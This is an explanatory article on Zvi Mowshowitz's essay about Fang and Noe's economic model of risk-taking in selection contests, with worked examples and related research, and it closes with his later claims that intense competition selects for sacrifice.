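# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Less Competition, More Meritocracy?" and the claim that intense competition selects for sacrifice

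## The 2019 post and the contest model it examines

"Less Competition, More Meritocracy?" is a 2019 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. It is a critical reading of an economics paper with the same title, and concerns how selection contests, such as hiring rounds, promotions and university admissions, change as they get harder to win. The paper's central claim is that contestants gamble more as competition grows, and that past a certain point the gambling cancels the benefit an employer or university hoped to get from having more contestants.

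The economists Dawei Fang, of the University of Gothenburg, and Thomas Noe, of Oxford, circulated their argument under other titles, including *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), before renaming it *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (2018) by October. They posted it to SSRN, a repository of working papers, on 5 December. That month the economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *Can less competition mean more meritocracy?*, and answered "I am not so sure". Mowshowitz found the paper through Cowen's link and posted his analysis in 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Users later nominated the post for *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, which admitted only posts written that year. The Journal of Labor Economics published the paper three years after the post, as *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (2022).

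A LessWrong moderator "curated" the post, which means recommending it to the whole site. The moderator had used its ideas to think about questions such as how much faster science should move now that it can recruit from a far larger pool. Even after two readings, the moderator could not always tell which points came from the paper and which from Mowshowitz. The distinction matters because one of the post's most memorable claims is not true of the paper's model.

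Mowshowitz's post is about risk-taking. He does not argue in it that the winners of intense contests are the people who sacrifice most. The closest he comes is a warning near the end that people can spend years preparing for hard, high-stakes tests, which he says moves away from the paper's subject. He makes the stronger claim in later posts.

### Free gambles with a floor at zero

In Fang and Noe's model, n contestants (the contest size) compete for m places (the selection quota), with m smaller than n. Everyone knows both numbers. Each contestant is strong with probability θ and weak otherwise, independently of the rest. Contestants know only their own type. The designer, who runs the contest, knows nobody's type and wants strong winners.

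A contestant who takes no risks gets a fixed score, which is higher for strong contestants than for weak ones. The strength ratio, r, is the strong score divided by the weak score. Any contestant can instead take a fair gamble, exchanging the fixed score for any random score that has the same average and never falls below zero. For example, someone who would score 1 for certain can take a one-in-five chance of scoring 5 and otherwise score 0. The m highest scores win. Contestants care only about winning, so they gamble whenever a more variable score improves their chances, which economists call strategic risk-taking.

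The floor at zero matters because without it, a weak contestant could reach almost any score almost every time and balance the average with a tiny chance of an extremely negative one. Strength would then make almost no difference. With the floor, a contestant who aims for a high score must accept a real probability of a low one.

The assumption that contestants can freely take gambles of any shape is extreme, though common in models of election campaigns and fund-manager competitions. Fang and Noe also cite field studies of mutual funds and NASCAR racing, and an experiment with finance professionals, as evidence that people take more risk when competition is fierce. Those studies support the behaviour the model assumes, but they don't test its conclusions about who gets selected.

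### Conceding or challenging

If a strong contestant's average score is r times a weak contestant's, the weak one can always play exactly as a strong contestant would with probability 1/r and score zero the rest of the time. This gamble matches the weak contestant's average and wins exactly 1/r as often as a strong contestant does. So if strong contestants are five times as strong, a weak one can always secure a fifth of their chance of winning.

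Weak contestants can instead concede to the strong ones and compete only with each other for the remaining places. If this gives a weak contestant at least 1/r of a strong contestant's chance, copying the strong gains nothing. The result is a concession equilibrium, in which weak contestants never outscore strong ones. If conceding gives them a smaller chance than that, weak contestants gamble on high scores and sometimes beat strong ones, which is a challenge equilibrium.

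Fang and Noe prove that any given combination of n, m, θ and r produces exactly one of the two. Adding contestants or removing places makes a challenge more likely, because beating the other weak contestants is then less likely to win a place. A smaller strength ratio also makes a challenge more likely, because it makes copying easier.

### Why winner quality stops rising

Winner quality is the probability that a selected contestant is strong. In a concession equilibrium it is as high as possible for the given n and m, because strong contestants fill the places before any weak one is selected. In a challenge equilibrium it depends on how much more often strong contestants win than weak ones do.

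Suppose some score offered an unusually good chance of winning for its height. Contestants would aim their gambles at it until the crowding removed the advantage. When strong and weak contestants are using overlapping ranges of scores, this process leaves the chance of winning proportional to the score, from zero up to the score that wins for certain. Someone whose scores average r times as high therefore wins r times as often. A share θ of the contestants are strong and a share 1 − θ are weak, so strong and weak winners appear in the proportion θr to 1 − θ, and

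winner quality = θr / (θr + 1 − θ).

Neither n nor m appears in the formula. With a very large field, the contest behaves like a raffle in which each strong contestant holds r tickets and each weak one holds one. Adding more contestants in the same proportions does not change the odds that a strong one wins.

Suppose four candidates compete for one job, each has a 10% chance of being strong (θ = 0.1), and the strength ratio is 5. If weak candidates concede, a strong candidate gets the job whenever at least one is competing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. Each weak candidate wins 18.2% of the time and each strong one 86.0%. A weak candidate who copied the strong would win a fifth as often as a strong one, or 17.2% of the time, so conceding is slightly better.

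If a fifth candidate applies, a weak candidate would have a 13.1% chance by conceding and a 16.4% chance by copying. So the weak candidates start to challenge, and winner quality becomes 0.5/1.4, or 35.7%. It stays there however many more candidates apply.

| Candidates | Weak candidates | Chance of a strong winner | Chance if nobody gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | concede | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 | concede | 27.1% | 27.1% |
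| 4 | concede | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 5 | challenge | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 10 | challenge | 35.7% | 65.1% |
| 20 | challenge | 35.7% | 87.8% |

This ceiling appears because contestants choose how much their results depend on luck, and they choose to depend on it more as the field grows. Fang and Noe contrast their result with one that Dmitry Ryvkin published in 2010, in which contestants have no control over luck and a larger pool always raises the expected ability of the winner.

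It also holds in a version of the model where contestants can work to raise their average score. The strength ratio r then depends on how much less effort a given score takes a strong contestant, and on how steeply the required effort rises with the score. If the same score takes a weak contestant twice as much effort as a strong one, and effort rises with the square of the score, r is 2 in a challenge equilibrium. If effort rises with the cube, r falls to about 1.4. In both cases r doesn't depend on contest size or quota, so a bigger field still doesn't change the ceiling.

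### The cliff that the paper does not contain

Mowshowitz describes the switch between equilibria as a cliff, and writes that the candidate who tips the contest over it "makes things much worse". He compares the designer's problem to The Price Is Right, the game show where the best guess is the closest one that does not go over, and he thinks overshooting is worse than undershooting by a good margin. If there are ten jobs to fill and a tenth of applicants are strong, he suggests that interviewing ninety people might be better than interviewing a hundred.

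In Fang and Noe's model, adding contestants who are as likely to be strong as the existing ones never makes the outcome worse (Theorem 1). Below a threshold size, each addition improves the outcome, and from the threshold onward additions leave it unchanged. Winner quality is always the lower of the ceiling, which is the same for every n, and the quality that would result if strong contestants always came first, which rises with n. It therefore never falls as n grows. In the example above, the fifth candidate raises the chance of a strong winner from 34.4% to 35.7%.

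At the threshold, a gap opens between the actual result and the result without gambling, which would have been 41.0% with five candidates. Mowshowitz may have had that gap in mind, but it is a missed gain. An employer who interviews a hundred people instead of four pays for the extra interviews but doesn't get a worse hire. Later in the post, Mowshowitz replaces the two types with a continuous range of skill and reports that adding equally good candidates now never hurts, as if this were a departure from the paper, but it was already true in the paper's model.

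Mowshowitz also misdescribes the concession equilibrium when he says strong candidates take no risk in it. In Fang and Noe's solution, they gamble against each other. If they all scored the same, any one of them could finish just above the rest by accepting a tiny chance of a bad score. Mowshowitz makes this point a few paragraphs later, but he presents it as a correction to the model, though it is already part of Fang and Noe's solution. The mistake is harmless because the strong candidates still all finish above the weak ones.

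Fang and Noe prove that if the weak are already challenging, adding outsiders who are less likely to be strong strictly lowers the quality of selection, even when considering them costs nothing. The formula shows the direction of the effect. With r still at 5, the ceiling is 35.7% when one candidate in ten is strong and 20.8% when one in twenty is. A company choosing a chief executive can therefore do better with an internal contest, even though the best outsider may be better than anyone inside. Mowshowitz gets this right, and his first practical rule, that the quality of additional applicants usually matters more than their number, is based on it.

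A second reason to keep a field small applies even when the extra candidates are just as good. Gambling can itself do damage, as in volatile investment portfolios or falsified research. Fang and Noe show that cutting the number of contestants makes performances less risky without lowering winner quality, provided the smaller contest is still hard enough that weak contestants challenge strong ones. A cap on scores has the same effect if it is no lower than a strong contestant's average. So does a lottery among a larger group of high scorers, which the psychologist Barry Schwartz proposed for elite university admissions in 2007.

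### Promoting people who are probably not good enough

So far the number of places has been fixed, but a firm can choose how many of its staff to promote. To do so, it needs a way to weigh good promotions against bad ones. Fang and Noe simply count each strong winner as +1 and each weak winner as −1.

The paper works through a case with eight contestants, each as likely to be strong as weak, and a strength ratio of 2. If nobody gambled, the best quota would be four, the median number of strong contestants, even with ordinary bell-shaped luck. When contestants take strategic risks, the best quota is six.

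| Places | Weak contestants | Strong promoted (average) | Weak promoted (average) | Net value | Net value if nobody gambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | challenge | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| 4 | challenge | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.91 |
| 5 | challenge | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| 6 | concede | 3.96 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 7 | concede | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With five or fewer places, weak contestants challenge, and winner quality is at its ceiling of two thirds. Each added place brings, on average, two thirds of a strong winner and one third of a weak one, which is a net gain, so the firm keeps adding places. Adding a sixth place makes the weak contestants stop challenging, so better people fill the other five. That gain outweighs the sixth promotion itself, which is probably a bad one and would not be worth making on its own. If the strong always came first, the sixth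 person promoted would be weak about 85% of the time. A seventh place only lets in another weak contestant, because the weak have already stopped challenging.

The closest thing in the paper to Mowshowitz's cliff is the case of a firm that raises its standards by cutting promotions from six to five. The firm would gain 0.71 in net value if nobody gambled, but in the model it loses 0.26.

Fang and Noe connect this to the Peter principle, the half-joking rule from a 1969 book that organisations promote people beyond their competence. Their explanation contradicts an earlier one by the economist Edward Lazear, who saw luck in performance as a reason to set the bar higher. In Fang and Noe's model, contestants gamble more when the bar is higher, so lowering it removes some of the luck. They cite as evidence a finding that mutual funds replace only 14% of the managers in the lowest tenth by performance.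 The finding is consistent with the model but is weak support for it, since funds could have many other reasons for keeping poor managers. The case for lowering the bar also weakens as the strength ratio grows. The best quota then falls back towards the one a firm would choose if nobody gambled, because weak contestants facing much stronger rivals concede anyway.

When θr is below 1 − θ, the designer should not hold the contest at all. The ceiling on winner quality, which holds at any quota or contest size, is then under one half, so each place filled does more harm than good on average. A larger pool could make the contest worthwhile only without gambling. With twenty candidates, each with a one-in-ten chance of being strong, the designer would fill two places if there were no gambling and the strong could be counted on to come first, but should fill none if candidates gamble and the strength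 ratio is 5.

The single-job example above fails this test, since θr is 0.5 and 1 − θ is 0.9. Even at the contest's ceiling of 35.7%, an employer would be better off leaving the job empty, by Fang and Noe's accounting. This assumes that an empty job does no harm and that a weak hire is exactly as bad as a strong hire is good. Mowshowitz rejects the second assumption, arguing that a bad hire usually does far more harm than a good one does good, and concludes that contests break down more often than the paper implies. The arithmetic supports him, because with one candidate in ten strong, the strength ratio has to exceed 9 for the contest to be worth holding under equal weights, and 18 if a weak hire does twice as much harm as a strong one does good.

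## When a larger or harder contest still helps

The ceiling on winner quality depends on strong assumptions: contestants come in only two types, reason perfectly about each other, compete in a single round, and can enter and gamble for free. Mowshowitz changes these assumptions one at a time. He uses no equations, but several of his suggestions can be quantified with Fang and Noe's formulas.

### Skill that varies by degrees

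In the two-type model, all the weak contestants switch from conceding to challenging at the same contest size. Mowshowitz doubts that real people would do this, because they have different information and some don't think strategically. A few weak contestants would always try to pass as strong, and more would join them as the field grew. Strong contestants would also start to gamble as they felt less safe.

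The change becomes even smoother if skill varies continuously. Each contestant has a rough idea of their own skill and guesses what score will win a place. Those who can reliably reach that score take no risks, while the rest gamble on reaching it and score zero if they fail.

Suppose three candidates have average scores of 5, 10 and 20. If it takes a score of 10 to win, their chances are 50%, 100% and 100%, so the best candidate needs only half of their skill. If more people apply and the threshold rises to 20, the chances become 25%, 50% and 100%, which are proportional to skill. Raising the threshold further doesn't change how the three compare. At 40, for example, their chances are 12.5%, 25% and 50%. More competition therefore helps as long as the strongest candidates have more skill than they need to win, and the benefit fades gradually.

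Mowshowitz assumes that the chance of winning rises slowly at low scores, then steeply, then levels off, and he tells weaker contestants to aim for roughly the steepest point. They should aim higher, at the score where the chance of winning divided by the score is highest, because doubling the target only halves the chance of reaching it. This error doesn't affect his conclusion about larger pools.

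Mowshowitz's first practical rule, to put the quality of extra applicants before their number, still holds after this change. His second is to stop looking once the pool probably contains enough identifiable top candidates to fill every place, provided there are no exceptional people left to find whom the organiser would recognise. This second rule allows a longer search than the two-type model does. In the earlier hiring example, the model's gains end at five candidates, when the chance that at least one is strong is only 41%, and it takes seven candidates to raise that chance above one half.

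### Several rounds with fresh luck

An organiser could split a hundred candidates into ten contests of ten, then hold a final among the winners. If luck in the final is independent of luck in the first round, a weak candidate has to gamble successfully twice to win.

As long as weak candidates challenge in every round, each round multiplies the odds that the winner is strong by r. With one strong candidate in ten and r = 5, the odds change as follows.

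| Rounds | Odds that the winner is strong | Chance of a strong winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1 to 9 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 35.7% |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 73.5% |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 93.3% |

Each contest needs only enough contestants for the weak to challenge, which here means five in each first-round contest, four in each second-round contest and three in the final. Sixty candidates are enough to reach 93.3% this way, while a single contest among the same sixty would stay at 35.7%.

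The method fails when the same trick works in every round. Mowshowitz once made several basic interviewing mistakes that hurt him in session after session of an all-day job interview. Without them he would have interviewed much better but been hardly any better at the job. More sessions of the same kind would not have corrected for this, and a different kind of test might have introduced its own errors. If a trick carries over completely, the later rounds only repeat the first, and the chance of a strong winner stays at 35.7%.

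A commenter on LessWrong questioned this pessimism about extra tests, arguing that if each test has its own errors, they should partly cancel in the average. The commenter accepted that candidates can game some tests more easily than others, and that the organiser may not know which, but argued that the organiser could still combine the scores to limit the damage, for example by counting only each candidate's lowest score.

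When candidates can choose how much risk to take, counting the lowest of their test scores works much better than averaging them. For example, a weak candidate with an average score of 1 might want to match a strong one who scores 5. On a single test, the weak candidate can gamble on scoring 5 and succeed 20% of the time. If the organiser averages two tests, the candidate can gamble on scoring 10 in each, with a 10% chance each time. One success brings the average to at least 5, so the candidate still matches the strong one 19% of the time. If the lowest score counts, the candidate needs a 5 on both tests and succeeds only 4% of the time. Neither method helps against a trick that works on every test.

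### Making it costly to enter

Most applications take time or money. This can help the organiser by discouraging weak candidates, who are less likely to win and so have less reason to apply. Mowshowitz's example is Harvard, which could charge applicants a higher fee or require more work from them. It could also make its courses harder, so that weak students would expect to fail and wouldn't want a place.

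Suppose twenty people are thinking of applying for one job, each has a one-in-ten chance of being strong, and r is 5. If only the strong apply, each has a 43.9% chance of getting the job. A weak person who joined them would have a 19.6% chance, mostly because there might be no strong applicants. Any application cost between 19.6% and 43.9% of the job's value would therefore deter only the weak. The job would go to a strong candidate 87.8% of the time and otherwise stay empty. A larger pool would help again, because it would be more likely to contain someone strong.

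This calculation assumes that weak and strong applicants value the job equally and find the cost equally hard to bear. In practice, a fee deters poor applicants more than rich ones, whatever their ability.

Mowshowitz's third rule is that an organiser must either drive weak candidates away or reward them for revealing that they are weak. He admits it's hard to punish people for posing as strong without punishing weak candidates in general, and thinks rewarding honesty will often be easier. A concession equilibrium already rewards honesty to some extent, since weak contestants get the leftover places if they don't challenge.

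*Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (Whitmeyer, 2021) studies contestants who run a risky project, choose when to stop it, and pay a fee if they submit the result. When projects tend to improve over time, a higher fee raises total expected output. This result does not cover the ability of the winner.

### When gambling is expensive or limited

Mowshowitz thinks real gambles usually have bigger downsides and smaller possible gains than the model's. A driver two hours away might save fifteen minutes by driving recklessly, but can't save an hour. He says he could have taken the US Mathematical Olympiad exam another hundred times and never made the team.

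If gambling lowers a weak contestant's average score by a fifth, they can match someone five times as strong 16% of the time instead of 20%. If no gamble can reach a strong contestant's score, strong contestants always come first and every additional candidate helps.

But a low average return doesn't necessarily stop people from gambling. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two contestants are identical except that one starts ahead. The trailing contestant always takes the risky option, no matter how low its average return. The leader takes it if the return is high, or if the return is middling and the other contestant is about to drop out. A low average return may therefore protect selection mainly by making gambles fail more often.

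In gambling and trading, large risks are the default and much of the skill is in limiting them. A one-day trading competition will mostly pick people who were lucky. Mowshowitz advises judging contestants in such fields by how they chose and sized their bets, or by their results over a very long time.

### Four ways for the organiser to respond

Mowshowitz also considers how organisers can respond to gambling while judging, most directly by penalising it when they can see it. In a trading simulation they can see the size of each bet, and he thinks good admissions officers can usually tell when an applicant had professional help with an essay. In Fang and Noe's model the organiser sees only the scores. There is always an equilibrium in which a higher score is at least as good a sign of strength as a lower one. In that equilibrium the organiser has no reason to reject the top scorer, but could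 have one if they saw the gamble itself.

Organisers can also vary the number of winners. If three applicants turn up hung over, an employer can call in more people the next day, and if all three are excellent, the employer can try to hire them all. Many employers also decide on candidates one by one until they fill the job. Both practices make the contest more like a test against a fixed standard. Mowshowitz points out that a small field then no longer discourages weak candidates from gambling, because they have to meet the standard rather than beat each other.

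With free gambles, a bar that candidates know about can't raise the share of strong candidates among those selected above the maximum a contest can reach. If strong candidates average 5, weak ones average 1, and one candidate in ten is strong, a bar at 5 admits all the strong and a fifth of the weak. Of those who pass, 35.7% are strong, the same share as in a large contest. A bar at 3 admits a third of the weak, and the share falls to 25%. Raising the bar above 5 lowers the pass rates of strong and weak candidates by the same proportion, so fewer pass but the share who are strong doesn't change.

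The last response is to punish failure. A weak candidate who gambles on a bar of 5 fails four times out of five, so he does better to stay away if the penalty is worth more than a quarter of the prize. Strong candidates can pass without gambling, so they never face the penalty. Mowshowitz's examples range from public embarrassment on the television show American Idol to losing one's current job.

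Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) prove in *Winning ways* that punishing only the person who comes last in a ranked contest generally reduces risk-taking among equally able contestants. Punishing more of the low ranks increases risk-taking again, because finishing just above last place no longer avoids the punishment.

### Approving extra applicants and drawing lots

If a university can't change the number of applicants or places, Fang and Noe suggest using Schwartz's lottery, in which the university approves more applicants than it has places for and then draws lots. The lottery works as long as approval is still competitive enough for weak applicants to challenge strong ones.

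With twenty candidates for one place, one in ten of them strong and r = 5, the organiser could approve up to five and pick the winner from them by lottery. A score of 5.6 would then guarantee approval, so nobody would have a reason to aim higher, whereas without the lottery a candidate would need a score of 28 to be certain of winning. The winner would still be strong 35.7% of the time. Approving six would reduce this to 33.3%, since on average only two of the twenty are strong.

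Mowshowitz objects that the pool of applicants would change. Many more weak applicants would try their chances, strong ones would look elsewhere, and the university's reputation would suffer, which would make the pool even worse. If other universities did the same, students would put less work into becoming strong and more into sending out applications.

In the model, however, the lottery doesn't make applying more attractive to weak candidates. A weak candidate has a 17.9% chance of approval and then a one-in-five chance in the draw, which comes to 3.6%, the same as without the lottery. A flood of weak applicants would have to come from something the model leaves out. Applicants might put less into preparation, for example, which would make a long shot more worthwhile. Mowshowitz's worry is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it.

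### The laboratory evidence

Fang, Noe and colleagues tested the theory of risk-taking in early 2023 with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student chose a gamble by placing 100 markers, each representing a 1% probability, on scores from 0 to 50. The markers' average score could not exceed 9. A computer then drew a score from each student's gamble, and the highest scores in the group won the largest prizes. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of two, four or six, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random.

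There were seven versions of the contest. The spread of the gambles is their standard deviation, and the prizes are in experimental currency.

| Contestants | Prizes, from lowest to highest | Predicted spread | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.40 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.20 | 5.41 |
| 4 | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.49 | 5.91 |
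| 4 | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.21 | 9.16 |
| 2 | 10, 370 | 5.20 | 6.20 |
| 6 | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.78 | 5.99 |

With one large prize, the spread rose from 6.20 with two contestants to 9.16 with four. The students responded in the predicted direction but only about three-fifths as strongly as predicted. Among the groups of four, the spread rose from 3.79 when three people won a large prize to 9.16 when only one did. The three versions in between came in the predicted order, although two of the differences between neighbouring versions were not statistically significant.

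Tripling both the contestants and the large prizes should also have increased the spread, but it didn't. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people gamble more when a smaller share of them can win, but not that they gamble more in a bigger contest with the same share of winners.

Every student had the same budget, so nobody was stronger than anyone else. The experiment therefore tests how people take risks but can't test the quality of the winners. To test the ceiling, researchers would need to give some participants larger budgets and see how often those participants won as the groups grew. The field studies that Fang and Noe cite don't test the ceiling either.

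### Models in which competition does more good

In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) treat gambling as a possible benefit. In their model, scientists choose between safe projects and riskier ones that are more valuable if they succeed. The most valuable successes win prizes, and failed projects win nothing. When prizes are scarcer, scientists choose riskier projects. In a very large field where a quarter of the scientists can win, each chooses a project with a one-in-four chance of success. Gross and Bergstrom think this risk-taking may usefully counteract other incentives that make scientists too cautious.

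Higher stakes have a similar effect when scientists can choose whether to compete. Suppose an elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of them. If a paper there is worth twice as much as one elsewhere, half of the scientists try for it with projects that have an even chance of success. If it is worth five times as much, they all try, and each project's chance of success falls to one in four.

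Gross and Bergstrom also look at two researchers of unequal skill. The more skilled one takes more risk, because risky projects are especially hard for the less skilled. If the better researcher has a 50% chance of succeeding at a project, the other has 25%, but if the better one has 10%, the other has only 1%. In Fang and Noe's model, by contrast, a weak contestant can match any strong performance with probability 1/r, however high the score. If real gambles are more like Gross and Bergstrom's, a harder contest might favour the strong, though they don't calculate how often each researcher wins.

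A larger field always helps when contestants have no control over their luck, as in Ryvkin's 2010 model. Fang and Noe note that Ryvkin found similar results for knockout and round-robin tournaments, and that his main result extends to contests with several places.

In a 2003 model by Hans Hvide and Eirik Kristiansen, contestants can only choose between two fixed strategies. In one example, a larger pool of contestants lowers the winner's expected ability. The cliff Mowshowitz described can therefore exist, but not in the model he was discussing.

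A small field can also be better for reasons unrelated to gambling. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) concerns contests of effort in which the organiser knows something about contestants' ability beforehand. In numerical tests, a contest between two shortlisted people produced a better top performance than the best open winner-take-all contest. This was true even when the ability estimates were 40% noise, enough to exclude some of the most able contestants by mistake. The measure of success here is the best performance, so the result doesn't contradict Ryvkin's.

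An organiser who cares most about effort may want a harder contest. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) prove in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that when contestants choose both their effort and their gambles, giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort under a wide range of assumptions about how burdensome effort is. If contestants can't gamble and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, giving the winner everything produces the least effort.

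Without gambling, contestants can only make their results unpredictable by varying how hard they work, which is more of a strain than working steadily if each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If they can gamble, they can work at a constant level and leave the variation to luck. All the contestants in this model are equally able, so it doesn't cover selection by ability. But many firms use promotions both to motivate staff and to find the best people. Kim and colleagues' result favours a single large prize for motivating staff, while Fang and Noe's often favours promoting more people for finding the best ones.

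## From taking risks to sacrificing everything else

In the contests described so far, contestants mostly risk only their chance of winning. The last three of Mowshowitz's six practical rules are about contests where entrants lose more than that.

Rule 4 is that hard, high-stakes contests become "highly toxic resource monsters" if people can improve their chances by gaming them or by spending more time and money on them. Sometimes this is acceptable. Professional athletes put most of the rest of their lives on hold, but winning games is what the public wants from them. Exams are worse, because much of what pupils do to score well has little use afterwards. Mowshowitz has heard that pupils in much of China drop everything for years to cram for the university entrance exam.

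This claim is about waste. If every pupil crams for the same number of hours, they all lose that time and their ranking stays the same. Showing that the winners are those who gave up the most requires a further argument.

Rule 5 is that rewards should not depend on the score alone, because people will game any scoring system. This is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Thomas, 2019, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*). Mowshowitz wants people outside the contest to reward what the score leaves out, strongly enough to compete with the prize. Magic players, for example, care about a tournament winner's style as well as the result.

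This remedy depends on people continuing to value what the score omits. They can stop doing so through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. For example, someone takes up exercise for their health, adopts a simple measure such as weight, and ends up caring about their weight instead of their health.

Rule 6 is that contestants should not know too much about how the organiser judges them. The earlier pass-mark example shows why this can work. Weak candidates, who average 1, gamble if they know that the pass mark is 5, and 20% of them pass. But if they think there is a 25% chance that the pass mark is 1, they do better to score 1 for certain, because that gives them a 25% chance of passing instead of 20%. If the pass mark is in fact 5, only strong candidates pass.

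Keeping selection criteria secret makes decisions less fair and decision-makers less accountable, and Mowshowitz acknowledges some of this. He writes that powerful people hide their criteria to keep others anxious to please them, change results they dislike, avoid lawsuits, and consider things the law forbids. He wants to reward decision-makers who explain themselves despite these incentives, which is hard to reconcile with keeping criteria secret. A rejected candidate who doesn't know the criteria can't show that the employer applied them unfairly, while a candidate with friends inside may learn them. Exam boards avoid some of these problems by publishing the syllabus and hiding only the questions.

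Mowshowitz returned to the post about two years later, in *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, having forgotten that he wrote it. He now thought it had missed a more important question, which was how people behave when they expect life to be a series of such contests. If they can't win honestly, they may turn to cheating, deception or rent seeking (capturing wealth instead of creating it), and more so if insiders have an advantage. He said the post implied "a much broader critique" but never explored it. By then he had developed a related critique in the Immoral Mazes sequence, a series of posts about corporate life.

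### Giving up what the score does not count

The sequence starts from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) that asks why people keep up arrangements they all hate. He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for competition that leaves everyone worse off. In such a competition, someone finds a way to get more of what everyone is competing for by giving up something else they value. The others have to do the same or lose. In the end, they are all about as competitive as before, but without the thing they gave up.

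One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but pollution from each one costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, they each earn $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others fall to $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

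Mowshowitz connects this to Goodhart's law in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. Anything else people value takes time or money they could spend on competing. Pressure to maximise one thing therefore works against everything else, except what people deliberately protect or what happens to help them compete. The simplest way competition leads to sacrifice is that contestants give up other values to raise their scores. This goes further than Goodhart's law, under which a score can stop tracking merit without anyone giving up anything important.

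Mowshowitz doesn't think the world usually works this way. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critique on the blog Nintil, gives some reasons. People usually deal with each other more than once, care at least a little about others, and develop norms against destructive behaviour. Rivals can also stop fighting. Many of PayPal's staff worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com until the two companies agreed to merge in 2000.

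Mowshowitz's own explanation is that competition is rarely perfect. In perfect competition, sellers offer identical products, buyers know every price, and anyone can enter or leave the market freely. The price falls to the cost of production, so a seller who spends extra on other values goes out of business.

Real markets leave businesses more room for goals besides winning. In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), Mowshowitz describes farmers who grow the tomatoes they like best and customers who pay extra to buy from people they know. He also found the same packet of butter for $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three New York supermarkets a few blocks apart. A business that doesn't have to match every rival has slack, meaning time, money or freedom that it doesn't need to use to win. Mowshowitz calls competition "good and necessary", and credits robust but imperfect competition with creating everything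 of value.

The danger is greatest in what he calls super-perfect competition, which is close to perfect except that people can't leave freely, so they do worse than break even. His examples include airlines, ride-sharing companies and the dollar auction, a game in which the two highest bidders for a dollar both pay their bids. Each keeps bidding to avoid losing what they have already offered, and the winner can pay far more than a dollar.

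Commenters on LessWrong objected that when economists say perfect competition eliminates profit, they mean that sellers earn no more than they could in their next best occupation, which may still be a good living. Mowshowitz replied that he was describing a world where every market is perfectly competitive, so that no better occupation is left. He later wrote that he stood by the argument but would look for a different approach if he were starting again. The commenters are right about ordinary markets. People who can move to something better have no reason to stay in a contest where they lose more than they gain, so the sacrifice claim is strongest where leaving is hard.

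### Competing with people who seem equally able

In *Mazes Sequence Summary*, Mowshowitz reduces the claim to the principle that sufficiently intense competition along a single axis "destroys all". His main case is middle management in large American corporations, as described by the sociologist Robert Jackall in his 1988 book *Moral Mazes*. Too many managers compete for too few promotions, and they find it hard to leave because much of their knowledge, status and network would be worthless elsewhere.

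The managers also believe that everyone above a certain level is about equally good at the job. One told Jackall that the difference between a vice-president, an executive vice-president and a general manager was negligible. So promotion depends on other things, such as long hours and loyalty to the right people. Senior managers in the companies Jackall studied commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office. According to Mowshowitz, ambitious managers choose their friends, their hobbies and even their spouses to help their careers.

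This gives contestants a second reason to sacrifice, because they can't get ahead by being better at the job if the people deciding on promotions see no difference in ability. That holds even if those people are wrong, and Mowshowitz is "supremely confident" that they are. He thinks good and bad managers differ enormously at every level.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration and not part of Mowshowitz's argument. Suppose that a contestant's score is merit plus sacrifice, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σM and σS. On average, the share of a winner's lead over the average contestant that comes from sacrifice is

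σS² / (σM² + σS²).

The share is 50% if merit and sacrifice vary equally, and 90% if merit varies only a third as much as sacrifice. The table gives the winner's average lead in merit and in sacrifice, in units of σS.

| Contestants | Lead in merit (equal spreads) | Lead in sacrifice (equal spreads) | Lead in merit (merit spread cut to a third) | Lead in sacrifice (merit spread cut to a third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
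| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.26 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.34 | 3.08 |

Winners of larger contests have given up more, but they are also more able, and the balance between the two stays the same. Harder selection alone therefore isn't enough to make sacrifice matter more than merit.

Contestants may become more alike in merit. An early round that measured merit perfectly and passed only the top 2% would cut the spread of merit to about a third. If the early round selected on total score instead, and merit and sacrifice started with equal spreads, both spreads would narrow by the same amount and sacrifice would still account for half of the winners' lead. The claim therefore fits careers in which employers select first for ability and later for commitment. It also fits Jackall's managers, whose abilities may differ widely but hardly affect their scores.

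Sacrifice also matters more if a few people take it to extremes that a bell curve would almost never produce. Suppose one contestant in a thousand gives up everything else and gains ten points by doing so, while the others vary as before. The chance that at least one such person enters is 2% in a contest of 20 people and 99% in a contest of 5,000. The winner of the larger contest is then usually the best of a handful of extremists, even though many other contestants may be more able.

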